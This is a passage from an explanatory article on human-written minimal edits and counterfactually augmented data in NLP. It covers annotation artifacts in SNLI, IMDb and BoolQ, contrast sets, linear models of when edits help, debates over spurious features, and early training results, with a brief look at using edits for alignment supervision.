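# Human-written minimal edits as alignment supervision: artifacts, annotator bias and cost

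## What minimal edits are and how people are asked to write them

A minimal edit is a small change that a person makes to a text to alter one chosen property while keeping the rest the same. An editor might reword a sexist post until it is harmless, or turn a hostile film review into a friendly one while keeping the plot summary and the actors' names. The property is usually a label, the category that a dataset assigns to each text. Researchers in natural language processing collect such edits to train and test classifiers, which are programs that assign labels. Training data that combine original texts with versions that people edited to flip the label are called counterfactually augmented data, or CAD.

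Minimal edits could also be used for alignment supervision, which means training an AI model to behave as people want or auditing whether it does. People want models to avoid harm and deception, among other things, and both are harder to define than whether a reviewer liked a film. But the method started with film reviews and photo captions, and it is easiest to see how it works there.

### What a label leaves out

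Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset* contains 50,000 labelled reviews from the film site IMDb, half for training and half for testing, all strongly for or against the film. The task is to decide whether a review is positive or negative. Each label applies to a whole review and doesn't show which words make the review positive or negative, so a classifier trained on these labels will use anything that correlates with them.

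In *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) trained linear classifiers, which give each word a fixed weight, on about 1,700 of these reviews. "Romantic" was one of the strongest signs of a positive review, and "horror", "script" and "minutes" were signs of a negative one. Many people like horror films, so "horror" is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in one dataset but may not in another. A robust feature keeps the same relation to the label when the data source changes, and "captivating" is probably close to that.

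Ordinary statistics can't distinguish spurious features from genuine ones, since both predict the label in the available data. Kaushik and his co-authors therefore borrowed a definition from causal inference, in which an association is spurious if it comes from confounding, such as a common cause, and not from a causal path between the feature and the label. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that learns to diagnose a condition from patient notes written at several hospitals. The hospitals differ in writing style and in how often they see the condition, so a hospital's boilerplate text predicts the diagnosis across the pooled notes, even if it is useless within any one hospital. A classifier that relies on this text becomes less accurate at a new hospital.

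The two terms do not cover every case. "Boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance, so the word's relation to the label changes with the source. Feder and colleagues still do not call it spurious, because it bears directly on what the reviewer thought.

### Artifacts in sentence pairs

Spurious features can come from the world, as with the hospitals, or from the people who wrote the data. The best-known case of the second kind is a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of saying whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. The labels for these three relations are entailment, contradiction and neutral.

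Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which contains 570,152 sentence pairs. They recruited about 2,500 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker read a photo's caption without seeing the photo and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (perhaps true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

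The right label depends on both sentences, so a classifier that receives only the hypothesis should do about as well as one that always guesses the most common label, which is right 34% of the time on the SNLI test set. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone and reached 69.0%. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) independently reached 67.0% with a much simpler program that only counts words and pairs of neighbouring words. Researchers still use this check, which is called the hypothesis-only baseline. For example, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) trains one on a newer language model.

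The explanation lies in how the workers wrote. Someone who needs a false caption quickly can put the people in the photo to sleep, or write that nobody is there. Poliak and colleagues measured how far a single word $w$ gives away a label $l$ with the ratio

$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\text{count}(w, l)}{\text{count}(w)}$$

The ratio was 1.00 for "Nobody" and contradiction, over 52 occurrences, and 0.88 for "sleeping", over 108. According to Gururangan and colleagues, workers writing neutral hypotheses added a purpose or a cause ("because"), and their sentences were longer. For entailment, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or just cut words from the premise. The worked example in the instructions contains "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and the researchers suspect that it primed the workers to write this way.

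Gururangan's group used the term "annotation artifacts" for patterns that come from how annotators worked and that predict the label without reflecting the task. Artifacts also make good classifiers look better than they are. The group split the test set into examples that their crude program got right and examples that it got wrong, then ran three strong NLI models, which, unlike the program, received both sentences. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. Some of this large gap may exist because the hard pairs are harder for any reader.

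Deleting the examples in which a word gives away the label works badly. Each example is correctly labeled; "Nobody is outside", for instance, does contradict a caption about a crowd in a park. The problem is how often the word appears with each label. If a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word will then occur mostly in neutral and entailed sentences, and it will become a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing the patterns across labels instead. A minimal edit does this one text at a time, by producing a second text that has most of the same words but a different label.

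A third dataset helps show where artifacts come from. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) contains 16,000 yes/no questions, most of them from Google searches, each paired with a Wikipedia passage that contains the answer. The people who typed the questions did not know the answers, and annotators only had to find the passage and mark "yes" or "no". A large pretrained language model given only the question scored 64.5%, against 62.2% for always answering "yes". The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison with SNLI, but the question holds almost no clue to the answer when its writer has no label in mind. People who write minimal edits always have a label in mind, so their edits can be expected to carry artifacts of their own.

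### Revising under three rules

Most later CAD followed the way Kaushik and colleagues collected edits. They too used Mechanical Turk, and admitted only US residents who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 97%. The final data contain edits by 518 of the 713 workers who took part.

For the IMDb half of the project, the researchers dropped the longest fifth of the reviews, because long reviews are tedious to edit, and drew 2,500 from the rest, half positive and half negative. Two workers revised each review under three rules:

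1. The opposite label must apply to the revised text.
2. The text must remain coherent.
3. The worker must make no unnecessary changes.

The researchers read every revision over four weeks. They rejected about 2% because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. They approved no revision for 60 reviews and kept one revision, picked at random, for each of the remaining 2,440.

They then sorted the workers' techniques into eight types. One is to recast a fact as a hope, such as by changing "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Another is sarcasm, as when a worker put quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" and added "(who are they kidding?)". A third is to change the rating, as when 3 stars out of 10 became 8 and "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" became one of the "wildest". The other five mostly add, swap or weaken descriptive words and phrases.

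The ban on unnecessary changes is mainly what keeps single words from predicting the label. Suppose a worker turns a negative review into a positive one and leaves the word "horror" in place. The word now occurs once in a negative text and once in a positive one. If every editor does the same, $p(l \mid w)$ for "horror" is exactly one half and the word no longer helps a classifier, even if nobody knew in advance that it was a problem. A positive review written from scratch would satisfy the other two rules but lose this benefit, because it would share few words with the original.

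Yet the rule does not determine a single edit, because many different small changes can turn a negative review into a positive one. The researchers compared the edits of two workers who had revised the same review, dividing the number of word positions both had changed by the number at least one had changed. This overlap averaged 25.5%. It was 41.6% for reviews of up to about 50 words and fell to 16.2% for the longest.

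Sentence pairs needed a more elaborate design because there are three labels and two sentences to edit. Workers rewrote the hypothesis of an SNLI pair twice, once for each of the other two labels, and kept the premise fixed. In a separate task, they rewrote the premise twice and kept the hypothesis fixed. In one pair, the premise is that an elderly woman in a crowd is pushing a wheelchair, and the hypothesis is that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. A worker changed "woman" to "person" in the premise, which changed the label from entailment to neutral.

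Three other workers then judged whether the label fitted each new pair. When they agreed, the researchers accepted their verdict; otherwise, the researchers checked the pair themselves. They kept an original pair only if all four of its revisions were valid, and discarded about 9% of the data as a result. The workers judged only whether the labels were correct, not whether anyone would write such sentences. For example, one worker made "A tall person on a bike" follow from a premise about a woman in a cycling competition by changing the event to one "for people above 7 ft".

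Each surviving pair thus yields a family of five pairs: the original, two with a new premise and two with a new hypothesis. The original and the two pairs with new premises share the same hypothesis but have three different labels. A classifier that ignores the premise must give all three the same answer, so it gets exactly one right. But each rewritten hypothesis appears only once in the family, so such a classifier can still use the worker's writing habits to predict its label.

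### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) instead uses edits to repair tests. An ordinary test set is a random sample of the same data as the training set, so it has the same artifacts, and a model that relies on them passes. Because filling every gap in the data is infeasible, the paper proposes picking single test examples and closely examining the inputs most similar to each one.

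Their definitions start from the true decision boundary, by which they mean the division of all possible inputs into correct labels. Take a test example $x$, the pivot. The local decision boundary around $x$ is the set of all inputs $x'$ within some small distance $\epsilon$ of it, together with their correct labels $y'$:

$$\{(x', y') \mid d(x, x') < \epsilon\}$$

A contrast set $C(x)$ is any sample from this set, usually one in which $y'$ differs from the label of $x$. A model passes the contrast set if its prediction $\hat{y}$ equals $y'$ for every $(x', y')$ in $C(x)$. Contrast consistency is the share of contrast sets that the model passes. In practice, the researchers also required the model to answer the original correctly.

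This is a strict measure. The BoolQ contrast sets, for instance, contain 339 edited questions in 70 sets, an average of nearly six questions per set including the original. A model that answered each question correctly with probability 0.9, independently of the others, would answer every question correctly in only a little over half the sets.

Gardner and colleagues had no good numerical measure of the distance $d$ between two sentences, so they relied on the judgment of experts who knew the dataset well, in most cases its own authors. These experts first listed the phenomena that the dataset should cover, then altered test examples to involve each one. For BoolQ, they edited the question and left the passage alone. One passage states that every US president since John Adams in 1800 has lived in the White House. They changed the question "Does the president live in the White House?" (yes)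 to "Did George Washington live in the White House?" (no). BoolQ also exposed a weakness in the procedure, because its questions came from people's searches and there is no clear list of intended phenomena to work from.

Three experts edited the same 488 IMDb test reviews that Kaushik's crowdworkers had edited, and required each result to be factually consistent as well as coherent. In one review, they changed the viewer from "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and the feeling at the end from "quite sick" to "quite happy", but left a sentence about a bad newspaper review unchanged.

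The experts did not look at any model's answers while they edited, because doing so would have biased the edits towards one model's quirks and made them less useful for testing later models. They did think it acceptable to try a model on a few edits beforehand to decide which phenomena were worth the effort. They also kept the contrast sets out of the training data, because a model trained on such edits might learn new shortcuts from them, which is also a risk with CAD.

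Both kinds of edit differ from adversarial examples because they change the correct answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model changes its answer while the correct answer stays the same, for instance by adding a distracting sentence to a passage. Its author is looking for one model's mistakes, whereas Kaushik's workers and Gardner's experts had no particular model as the target. With their edits, a model makes a mistake if it doesn't change its answer to match the new correct one. Feder and colleagues call tests of the adversarial sort invariance tests and tests with label-changing edits sensitivity tests. A model can do well on one sort and badly on the other. For example, a program that answers "positive" to everything is perfectly invariant but fails sensitivity tests because its answer never changes.

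### Older pairs

Linguists have worked with minimal differences for much longer. In phonology, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and have different meanings, such as "pat" and "bat". The pair shows that English speakers treat /p/ and /b/ as distinct sounds, because nothing else could account for the difference in meaning.

The closest ancestor of minimal edits in artificial intelligence is the Winograd schema, a pair of sentences that differ in one or two words and contain an ambiguity that resolves in opposite ways (Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, *The Winograd Schema Challenge*). The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the original example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen, but changing "feared" to "advocated" makes it refer to the demonstrators. Hector Levesque proposed a test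 built from such pairs in 2010. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, explain that the test is appealing because a program that always picks the most recently mentioned noun gets one sentence of each pair right and the other wrong, as does any program whose clue does not involve the changed word.

The changed word itself can still give away the answer. Levesque's rules exclude a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together and a program could match them without understanding the sentence. It proved hard to settle how often is too often, and in which body of text. By 2019 language models were scoring above 90% on the schemas, and Kocijan and colleagues (several of whom had helped to create the challenge) concluded that solving them had not required common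 sense. Gardner's group accept a similar limit for contrast sets, which can show that a model's boundary is in the wrong place near the pivot but not that it is in the right place, because the experts sample only a few of the possible edits.

### From film reviews to what people want

The protocols assume that an editor can separate the property from "the rest". That assumption is mostly safe for film reviews, but it can fail even in simple cases. Feder and colleagues give the example of turning American English into British. "Colors" plainly becomes "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether the subject matter counts as part of the dialect. If the instructions don't cover this, each annotator decides. An editor who has to make a sexist post harmless faces the same decision, with more at stake. Deleting an insult and withdrawing the claim behind it are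 both small edits, but they imply different ideas of what was sexist about the post.

Edits can serve alignment supervision in three ways. They can train a classifier, such as a filter for harmful posts, by pairing each harmful text with a harmless near-copy. They can test a finished model by showing whether its answer changes when a few words turn an honest statement into a deceptive one. They can also correct a model's own answers, with a person editing what a chatbot wrote until it is acceptable. Developers then train chatbots on the original and edited answers as preference data, which are pairs of answers marked with which one is better. In this third use, the editor is not given a target label and has to decide what is wrong with the answer as well as how to fix it.

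## What mathematical models say an edit can teach

Counting words shows why a classifier can't use a word that editors leave in place, such as "horror". It doesn't show why the classifier should then do better on reviews from another source, or what happens when editors change only some of the relevant words. Researchers have studied both questions with small mathematical models, in which a text is a list of numbers and a classifier is a weighted sum of them. Real language is much more complex, but the models show what the benefits of editing depend on.

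### Noise on the features that matter

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used a model with four variables. A background variable $z$, such as a film's genre, influences two features of a review. One of them, $x_1$, determines the label $y$, and the other, $x_2$, does not:

$$x_1 = bz + u_1, \qquad x_2 = cz + u_2, \qquad y = ax_1 + u_y$$

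Here $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fixed strengths, and each $u$ is independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. In a review, $x_1$ might be the words of praise or complaint and $x_2$ the words associated with the genre. The correlation between $x_2$ and $y$ comes entirely from $z$, so $x_2$ is spurious.

Suppose a researcher fits $y$ by least squares, which means choosing the weights that make the average squared error as small as possible. With enough data, the weight on $x_1$ is $a$ and the weight on $x_2$ is zero. So the spurious feature does no harm as long as the classifier has the exact value of $x_1$. It matters once the classifier has only a noisy measurement. If $a$, $b$, $c$ and all the variances in the model equal 1, and the measurement error has variance $\sigma^2$, the formulas in the paper reduce to

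$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2\sigma^2}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{3 + 2\sigma^2}$$

An error variance of 1 gives weights of 0.6 and 0.2. At a variance of 3 the two weights are equal, and as the variance grows without limit, $\beta_1$ approaches 0 and $\beta_2$ approaches 0.5. Weight shifts to $x_2$ because $x_2$ carries information about $z$, and $z$ about $x_1$, so $x_2$ can partly replace the information lost to the error.

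The replacement works only while the link between $z$ and $x_2$ holds. If $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $c$ changes from 1 to −1 in data from a new source, the mean squared error (excluding the unpredictable noise in $y$) rises from 0.60 to 0.92. A regression that used only the noisy $x_1$ would have an error of 0.67 on both sources, which is slightly worse on the original source but clearly better on the new one.

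Noise on $x_2$ has the opposite effect. If $x_2$ also has a measurement error of variance 1, its weight falls from 0.2 to 0.125 and the weight on $x_1$ rises to 0.625. Kaushik and his co-authors predicted from this that noise on causal features should lower accuracy on out-of-domain tests (tests on data from a different source than the training data), and that noise on non-causal features may raise it.

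Words on a page have no measurement error, but the researchers suggest that a neural network trained on a limited number of texts represents them only imperfectly internally, which should have a similar effect. They admit this is speculative.

An edit in this model could be an intervention on $x_1$. The editor sets the opinion words by hand, so $z$ no longer controls them, and each value of $x_2$ occurs once with each label. The spurious feature then gets no weight, even if $x_1$ is noisy.

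Causation could instead run from the label to the text, meaning that the reviewer's opinion produces the words. Since the words are an imperfect sign of the opinion, a classifier will use $x_2$ even without measurement error. The editor then has to write the review that the same person would have written with the opposite opinion and everything else unchanged. This is hard because someone who hated a film would probably have discussed different scenes, and the rule against unnecessary changes prevents the editor from adding them.

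Kaushik and colleagues tested their prediction by adding noise to real training data. In about 1,700 IMDb reviews, they replaced either the words that editors had changed or all the other words with random words from the vocabulary. They trained several classifiers on this data, including a support vector machine (SVM), which is a simple linear model, and BERT, a pretrained neural language model. The out-of-domain test used Yelp reviews of local businesses.

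| Classifier | Words replaced by noise | Change on IMDb (points) | Change on Yelp (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | edited | about −11 | −28.7 |
| SVM | unedited | about −10 | +1.5 |
| BERT | edited | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| BERT | unedited | −16.1 | −13.6 |

The large losses from noise on edited words are weak evidence for the model, because those words mostly express the opinion and any theory would predict that destroying them lowers accuracy. The unedited words are more informative. Without them, the SVM became worse at IMDb reviews and slightly better at Yelp reviews, as the model allows. BERT lost accuracy on both, though less on Yelp. The predicted pattern did not appear when automatic methods chose the important words by taking those that most influenced a trained network. This suggests that the editors were supplying something the network had not learned.

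They also point out that spurious features sometimes remain useful. A link between genre and opinion in book reviews may fail for kitchen appliances but hold for audiobooks, where a classifier that ignores it would do worse.

### Edits that miss a feature

Kaushik's model has only one feature that matters, so an editor can't overlook any. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, allowed for several. In their model the label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and it generates a group of robust features $x_r$ and a group of spurious features $x_s$:

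$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\ \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\ \sigma_s^2 I)$$

The robust features of positive texts scatter around an average $\mu_r$ and those of negative texts around $-\mu_r$. The spurious features do the same around $\mu_s$ and $-\mu_s$. The two groups differ only in that the relation between $x_s$ and the label may change when the data come from another source. This can't be learned from the training data, so least squares puts weight on both groups, whereas the ideal classifier would put weight on $x_r$ alone.

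An edit adds a vector to $x$ and flips the label. The best edit leaves $x_s$ unchanged and shifts $x_r$ by $-2y\mu_r$, which moves it from the average of its own class to the average of the other. In the combined set of originals and edited copies, the average of $y x_s$ is zero, because it is $\mu_s$ in the originals and $-\mu_s$ in the copies, where the label has flipped but the spurious features are the same. The correlation between $x_r$ and $x_s$ cancels in the same way, so least squares gives exactly the ideal weights.

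The cancellation affects every feature that the editors leave unchanged, whether robust or spurious. The robust features consist of $x_{r1}$, which the editors change, and $x_{r2}$, which they leave alone. Because $x_{r2}$ also occurs equally often with both labels, its weight falls to zero along with that of $x_s$. Joshi and He illustrate this with a premise about a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The hypothesis says that the two children are eating something, and an editor changes "eating" to "drinking" to make it a contradiction. If the training data consisted of such pairs, a simple word-counting classifier would give weight only to the verbs. It would then miss the contradiction in "The three children near the lady are eating something", which a classifier trained without edits might have caught.

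Their Proposition 1 compares the two classifiers. It assumes that all features have unit variance and that $\lVert\mu_r\rVert = \lVert\mu_s\rVert = 1$, so the spurious signal is as strong as the robust one. The edits reach a share $m = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ of the robust signal. The loss is the average squared difference between a classifier's output and the ideal classifier's, on test data in which $x_s$ is unrelated to the label. Training without edits gives a loss of 1/6. Joshi and He conclude that training on incomplete edits gives a higher loss whenever $m$ is below $(1+\sqrt{13})/6$, or about 0.767.

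That figure results from a slip in the proof. Both $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$ follow the label, so they correlate with each other, and the proof leaves out the term for this correlation, $\mu_{r2}\mu_{r1}^T$. With the term restored, the loss from incomplete edits is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{m}{1+m} - \frac{2m}{1+m} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}$$

which exceeds 1/6 when $m$ is below 0.5. The qualitative conclusion survives, but the edits have to reach only half of the robust signal to break even, instead of three quarters.

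In the model, the ideal classifier is right on 84% of the test data, and the classifier trained without edits is right on 76%. Edits that reach 30% of the robust signal lower accuracy from 76% to 71%, while edits that reach 70% raise it to 80%. By the published threshold, the edits that reach 70% would have been harmful.

The break-even point also depends on how strong the spurious features are. If $\lVert\mu_s\rVert^2 = s$, the same calculation gives $m = 1/(1+s)$. When the spurious signal is a quarter as strong as the robust one, the edits must reach 80% of the robust signal to be worth making. When it is three times as strong, 25% is enough. So editing should help most on badly contaminated data, and it can easily do harm on fairly clean data.

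Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, analysed the same problem, which they call myopia, with a different measure. They compared the direction of each classifier's weights with that of the ideal weights. With Joshi and He's unit values, their formulas also give a break-even point of one half. They expect CAD to do well on sentiment, because few features determine the label and an edit usually changes most of them. In NLI, by contrast, an editor can change the label by changing any of several words and leave the rest alone.

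Variety among the editors helps a great deal. Suppose the robust signal consists of two equally strong parts, and half of the editors change the first while the other half change the second. Each part then keeps some of its correlation with the label, because only half of the edited copies weaken it. In Joshi and He's model with unit values, accuracy stays at 76% if all the editors change the same part, but rises to about 83% if they split this way. That is just short of the ideal 84% because the spurious features receive a small negative weight. Joshi and He call for more diverse edits, and they found that classifiers trained on one type of real edit often did badly on other types.

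The model omits interactions between features, so the word "not" can shift the label in only one direction, whatever it negates. The model also assumes that some features are robust.

### When no single word should count

Matt Gardner, who had led the work on contrast sets, rejected that last assumption for individual words in *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021). The paper starts from the idea that a sentence's meaning comes from how its words combine. "Amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. The paper defines a competency problem as a task in which no single feature gives any information about the label. With two labels, this means $p(y \mid x_i) = 1/2$ for every word $i$.

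Datasets that people create rarely have this property. To show why, the researchers model a writer who draws examples at random from an unbiased supply. If an example contains word $i$ and has label 0, the writer discards it with probability $r$ and draws again. They claim only that the outcome resembles the effect of human bias on data, not that people think this way.

The effect on the word is easy to work out. Of 200 draws that contain it, about 100 have each label. The writer keeps all 100 with label 1 and $100(1-r)$ of those with label 0. The share with label 1 is therefore

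$$p(y=1 \mid x_i) = \frac{100}{100 + 100(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

A writer who discards a fifth of the unwelcome examples ($r = 0.2$) produces a share of 0.556 instead of 0.5. Collecting more data from the same writer doesn't reduce this share, but it does make the bias easier to detect. The usual test statistic for $n$ occurrences of the word and an observed share $\hat{p}$ is

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - 0.5}{\sqrt{0.25/n}} = 2\sqrt{n}\,(\hat{p} - 0.5)$$

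For a one-sided test at the 5% level, $z$ must exceed 1.645. A share of 0.556 reaches this after about 220 occurrences, when the test has a roughly even chance of detecting the bias. But a dataset contains thousands of different words, and some will exceed this threshold by chance. Gardner and colleagues used a much stricter cutoff for SNLI, dividing a 1% significance level by the dataset's 28,000 words. With two labels and the same bias, that cutoff would require about 2,000 occurrences.

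Even so, they found many more biased words in SNLI than earlier researchers, who had looked for words that nearly determine the label, such as "nobody". The new test also detects slight biases in very common words, such as "for" and "to" in neutral hypotheses and "there" and "near" in entailed ones. These biases also affect classifiers. When the group fed single words to a neural model trained on SNLI, the model gave each label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for that label's 50 most biased words than for its 50 least biased. The researchers acknowledge that single words are odd inputs for an NLI model, so the effect within whole sentences may differ.

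*ToMATO* (2025) later applied the test to a new benchmark of questions about what characters think and feel. It reports that 1.16% of the words in its answer options are biased, compared with 3.34% to 6.04% in three similar benchmarks. About 5% of frequent words would fall outside the cutoff of $z = \pm 1.96$ even in unbiased data, so the percentages are a rough comparison at best. They also depend on the size of each benchmark.

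Using more writers would help if their biases differed, because the biases would tend to cancel, but it would not reduce biases the writers share, for example from reading the same instructions.

### How often an edit should change the label

Gardner and his co-authors then asked whether minimal edits could remove this kind of bias. They imagine taking a text from the biased dataset, changing it a little and labelling the result afresh, so the label may or may not change. Two quantities matter for each word. The edit sensitivity $s_i$ is the probability that the label changed, given that the edited text contains word $i$. The other, $e_i$, is the probability that the editor added the word, given that the edited text contains it. Their proposition states that, under strong independence assumptions, the word is unbiased in the edited texts if and only if at least one of these holds:

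- $r_i = 0$, so the word was unbiased to begin with;
- $e_i = 1$, so the word was always absent from the original;
- $s_i = 1/2$, so the label changed half of the time.

Only the third condition is practical, because unbiased data need no edits and adding every word to every text that lacks it would produce nonsense. This is why the advice is to flip the label about half of the time.

It is easiest to see why for a word that the editors leave in place ($e_i = 0$). The share with label 1 in the edited texts is then

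$$p_e(y'=1 \mid x'_i) = \frac{1 - r_i s_i}{2 - r_i}$$

With $r_i = 0.2$, edits that never change the label preserve the original share of 0.556. Edits that change it half the time bring the share to 0.5. If they always change it, the share is 0.444, so the word is just as biased in the other direction.

The proposition is about edited texts alone, whereas CAD, in which every edit flips the label, also includes the originals. A share of 0.556 in the originals and 0.444 in the edited copies averages to exactly 0.5. Flipping only half of the labels would leave the combined share at about 0.528. The advice to flip half of the labels therefore suits edited texts used on their own, while always flipping is right for words that survive the edit when the training data consists of matched pairs.

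Words that editors add are a bigger problem for both designs. Suppose editors often insert "not" to turn an entailed hypothesis into a contradiction and rarely insert it for any other purpose. "Not" will then predict contradiction in the edited texts, even if the originals were balanced. The proposition doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the choice of words is unrelated to the direction in which the label changes. Gardner's group say that human edits can't meet their assumptions, and they offer the result as a guideline. They recommend flipping about half of the labels, keeping the flips unrelated to which words change, and checking the data for bias during collection. The sensitivities they measured in existing edits varied widely across datasets.

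*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) proposes a related remedy for reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. An edit that improves one quality of an answer may also change its formatting or length. The researchers therefore add pairs of answers labelled as ties, which they make by matching two answers with a question that neither addresses. If the reward model has learned to favour bullet points, the ties teach it that bullet points should not raise the score of an irrelevant answer.

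### Is "amazing" a spurious cue?

Gardner and his co-authors hold that in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They concede that "amazing" is more common in positive reviews and that a practical classifier would benefit from using it. But they argue that this correlation reflects how people write reviews, and that a test a model can pass by spotting the word does not measure understanding.

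Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this treats very different correlations alike. In a dataset whose reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a complaint. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" usually leaves the label unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. Eisenstein therefore distinguishes whether a word is informative about the label from whether the label would stay the same if the word changed. The artifacts worth removing are words like "pizza", which are informative even though changing them doesn't affect the label.

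He also shows how unnatural a dataset without informative words would be. In his toy grammar, every sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated and an adjective. A writer can express approval with "is great" or "isn't disappointing", and disapproval with "is disappointing" or "isn't great". If 90% of approving sentences use "is great", the adjective will predict the label unless 90% of disapproving sentences use "isn't great". For the verb to be uninformative too, all four forms must be equally common. Even unbiased people don't talk like that, and a larger grammar would add more such conditions. Changing the adjective or the negation would still flip the label in such a dataset, so an uninformative word can still be relevant.

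Eisenstein concludes from this that statistics alone cannot identify the harmful correlations and that someone has to supply knowledge of the task. Minimal edits are one way to collect that knowledge. An editor who changes "amazing" and leaves "pizza" alone has recorded a judgment about which word matters.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe features by two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label changes if the feature is replaced, and the probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, and a classifier should ignore it. Negation in NLI is harder to classify because it often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a classifier must use it together with the rest of the sentence. Under their strict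 definition, any feature that is not fully sufficient is spurious. They admit that this may make every word spurious, even "amazing", and in practice they would accept a feature that is sufficient in most contexts.

Changing a word and checking whether the label changes shows only whether the word was necessary for that label. Testing whether it is sufficient requires texts that contain the same word but have different labels. Creating them means changing other words, which introduces other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested one NLI model on two sets of pairs in which most or all of the hypothesis's words also appeared in the premise, but the hypothesis did not follow from it. The model scored 56.2% on one set and 93.6% on the other. The harder set used constructions that were rare in the training data, so word overlap alone can't explain the low score.

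Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept that any word can mislead and argue that balancing words therefore fails. In a training set of four examples, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A classifier can still memorise the four word pairs, and it will then get "not very good" wrong. One could balance pairs too, then triples, and so on. But the label depends on combinations of words, so a dataset balanced for combinations of every length would leave a classifier nothing to learn.

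They also doubt that balancing is desirable. Readers fall back on likely meanings when the context is thin, for instance by assuming that someone who has received a gift is pleased. On this view, reading "amazing" as positive is a good default that the context can override. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, such as links between gender and occupation, which they think a model should be kept from using as defaults. In their example of a default gone wrong, a neural classifier labelled "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought" positive with 99.99% confidence, although the sentence doesn't reveal the writer's opinion. They would rather let the classifier abstain in such cases.

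Much of this disagreement is about purpose. Eisenstein's criterion is more useful for a filter that has to work on ordinary posts, because throwing away words that bear on the label would reduce accuracy for no gain. Gardner's stricter standard makes sense for a test meant to show understanding, even if no dataset fully meets it. Researchers seldom say which purpose they have in mind. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 relied on the causal definition. Most called a correlation spurious because it failed to generalise (126 papers) or was irrelevant to the task (104), and others because it was harmful (80) or because a human wouldn't use it (53). A paper could fall into several groups.

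These meanings can conflict. A word that names an ethnic group might predict hostile posts on every platform, so it would generalise, but a filter that used it could still harm the people it names. Whoever writes the editors' instructions has to decide which meaning applies.

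## Training experiments: when human edits help and when they do not

According to the linear models, edits improve a classifier if they change enough of the features that matter, and they help most when the original data are badly contaminated. Adding edits also enlarges the training set, which usually improves a classifier whatever the added examples contain. A fair test on real text therefore compares the edited set with a "size-matched" control, which has the same number of examples, all unedited.

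Most of the experiments on human edits date from 2019 to 2024 and used models with at most a few hundred million parameters. Today's language models are far larger, so the results are partly out of date.

### Film reviews

Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on 1,707 original film reviews, then tested them on 488 other originals and the edited versions of those reviews. One classifier was a Bi-LSTM, a neural network that reads text in both directions, with no pretraining. It classified 79.3% of the originals correctly but only 55.7% of the edited reviews, where guessing would give 50%. BERT's accuracy dropped much less, from 87.4% to 82.2%, perhaps because the spurious patterns in film reviews did not hold in the much larger set of text used to pretrain it. A Bi-LSTM trained only on edited reviews had the reverse problem, scoring 89.1% on edited reviews and 62.5% on originals.

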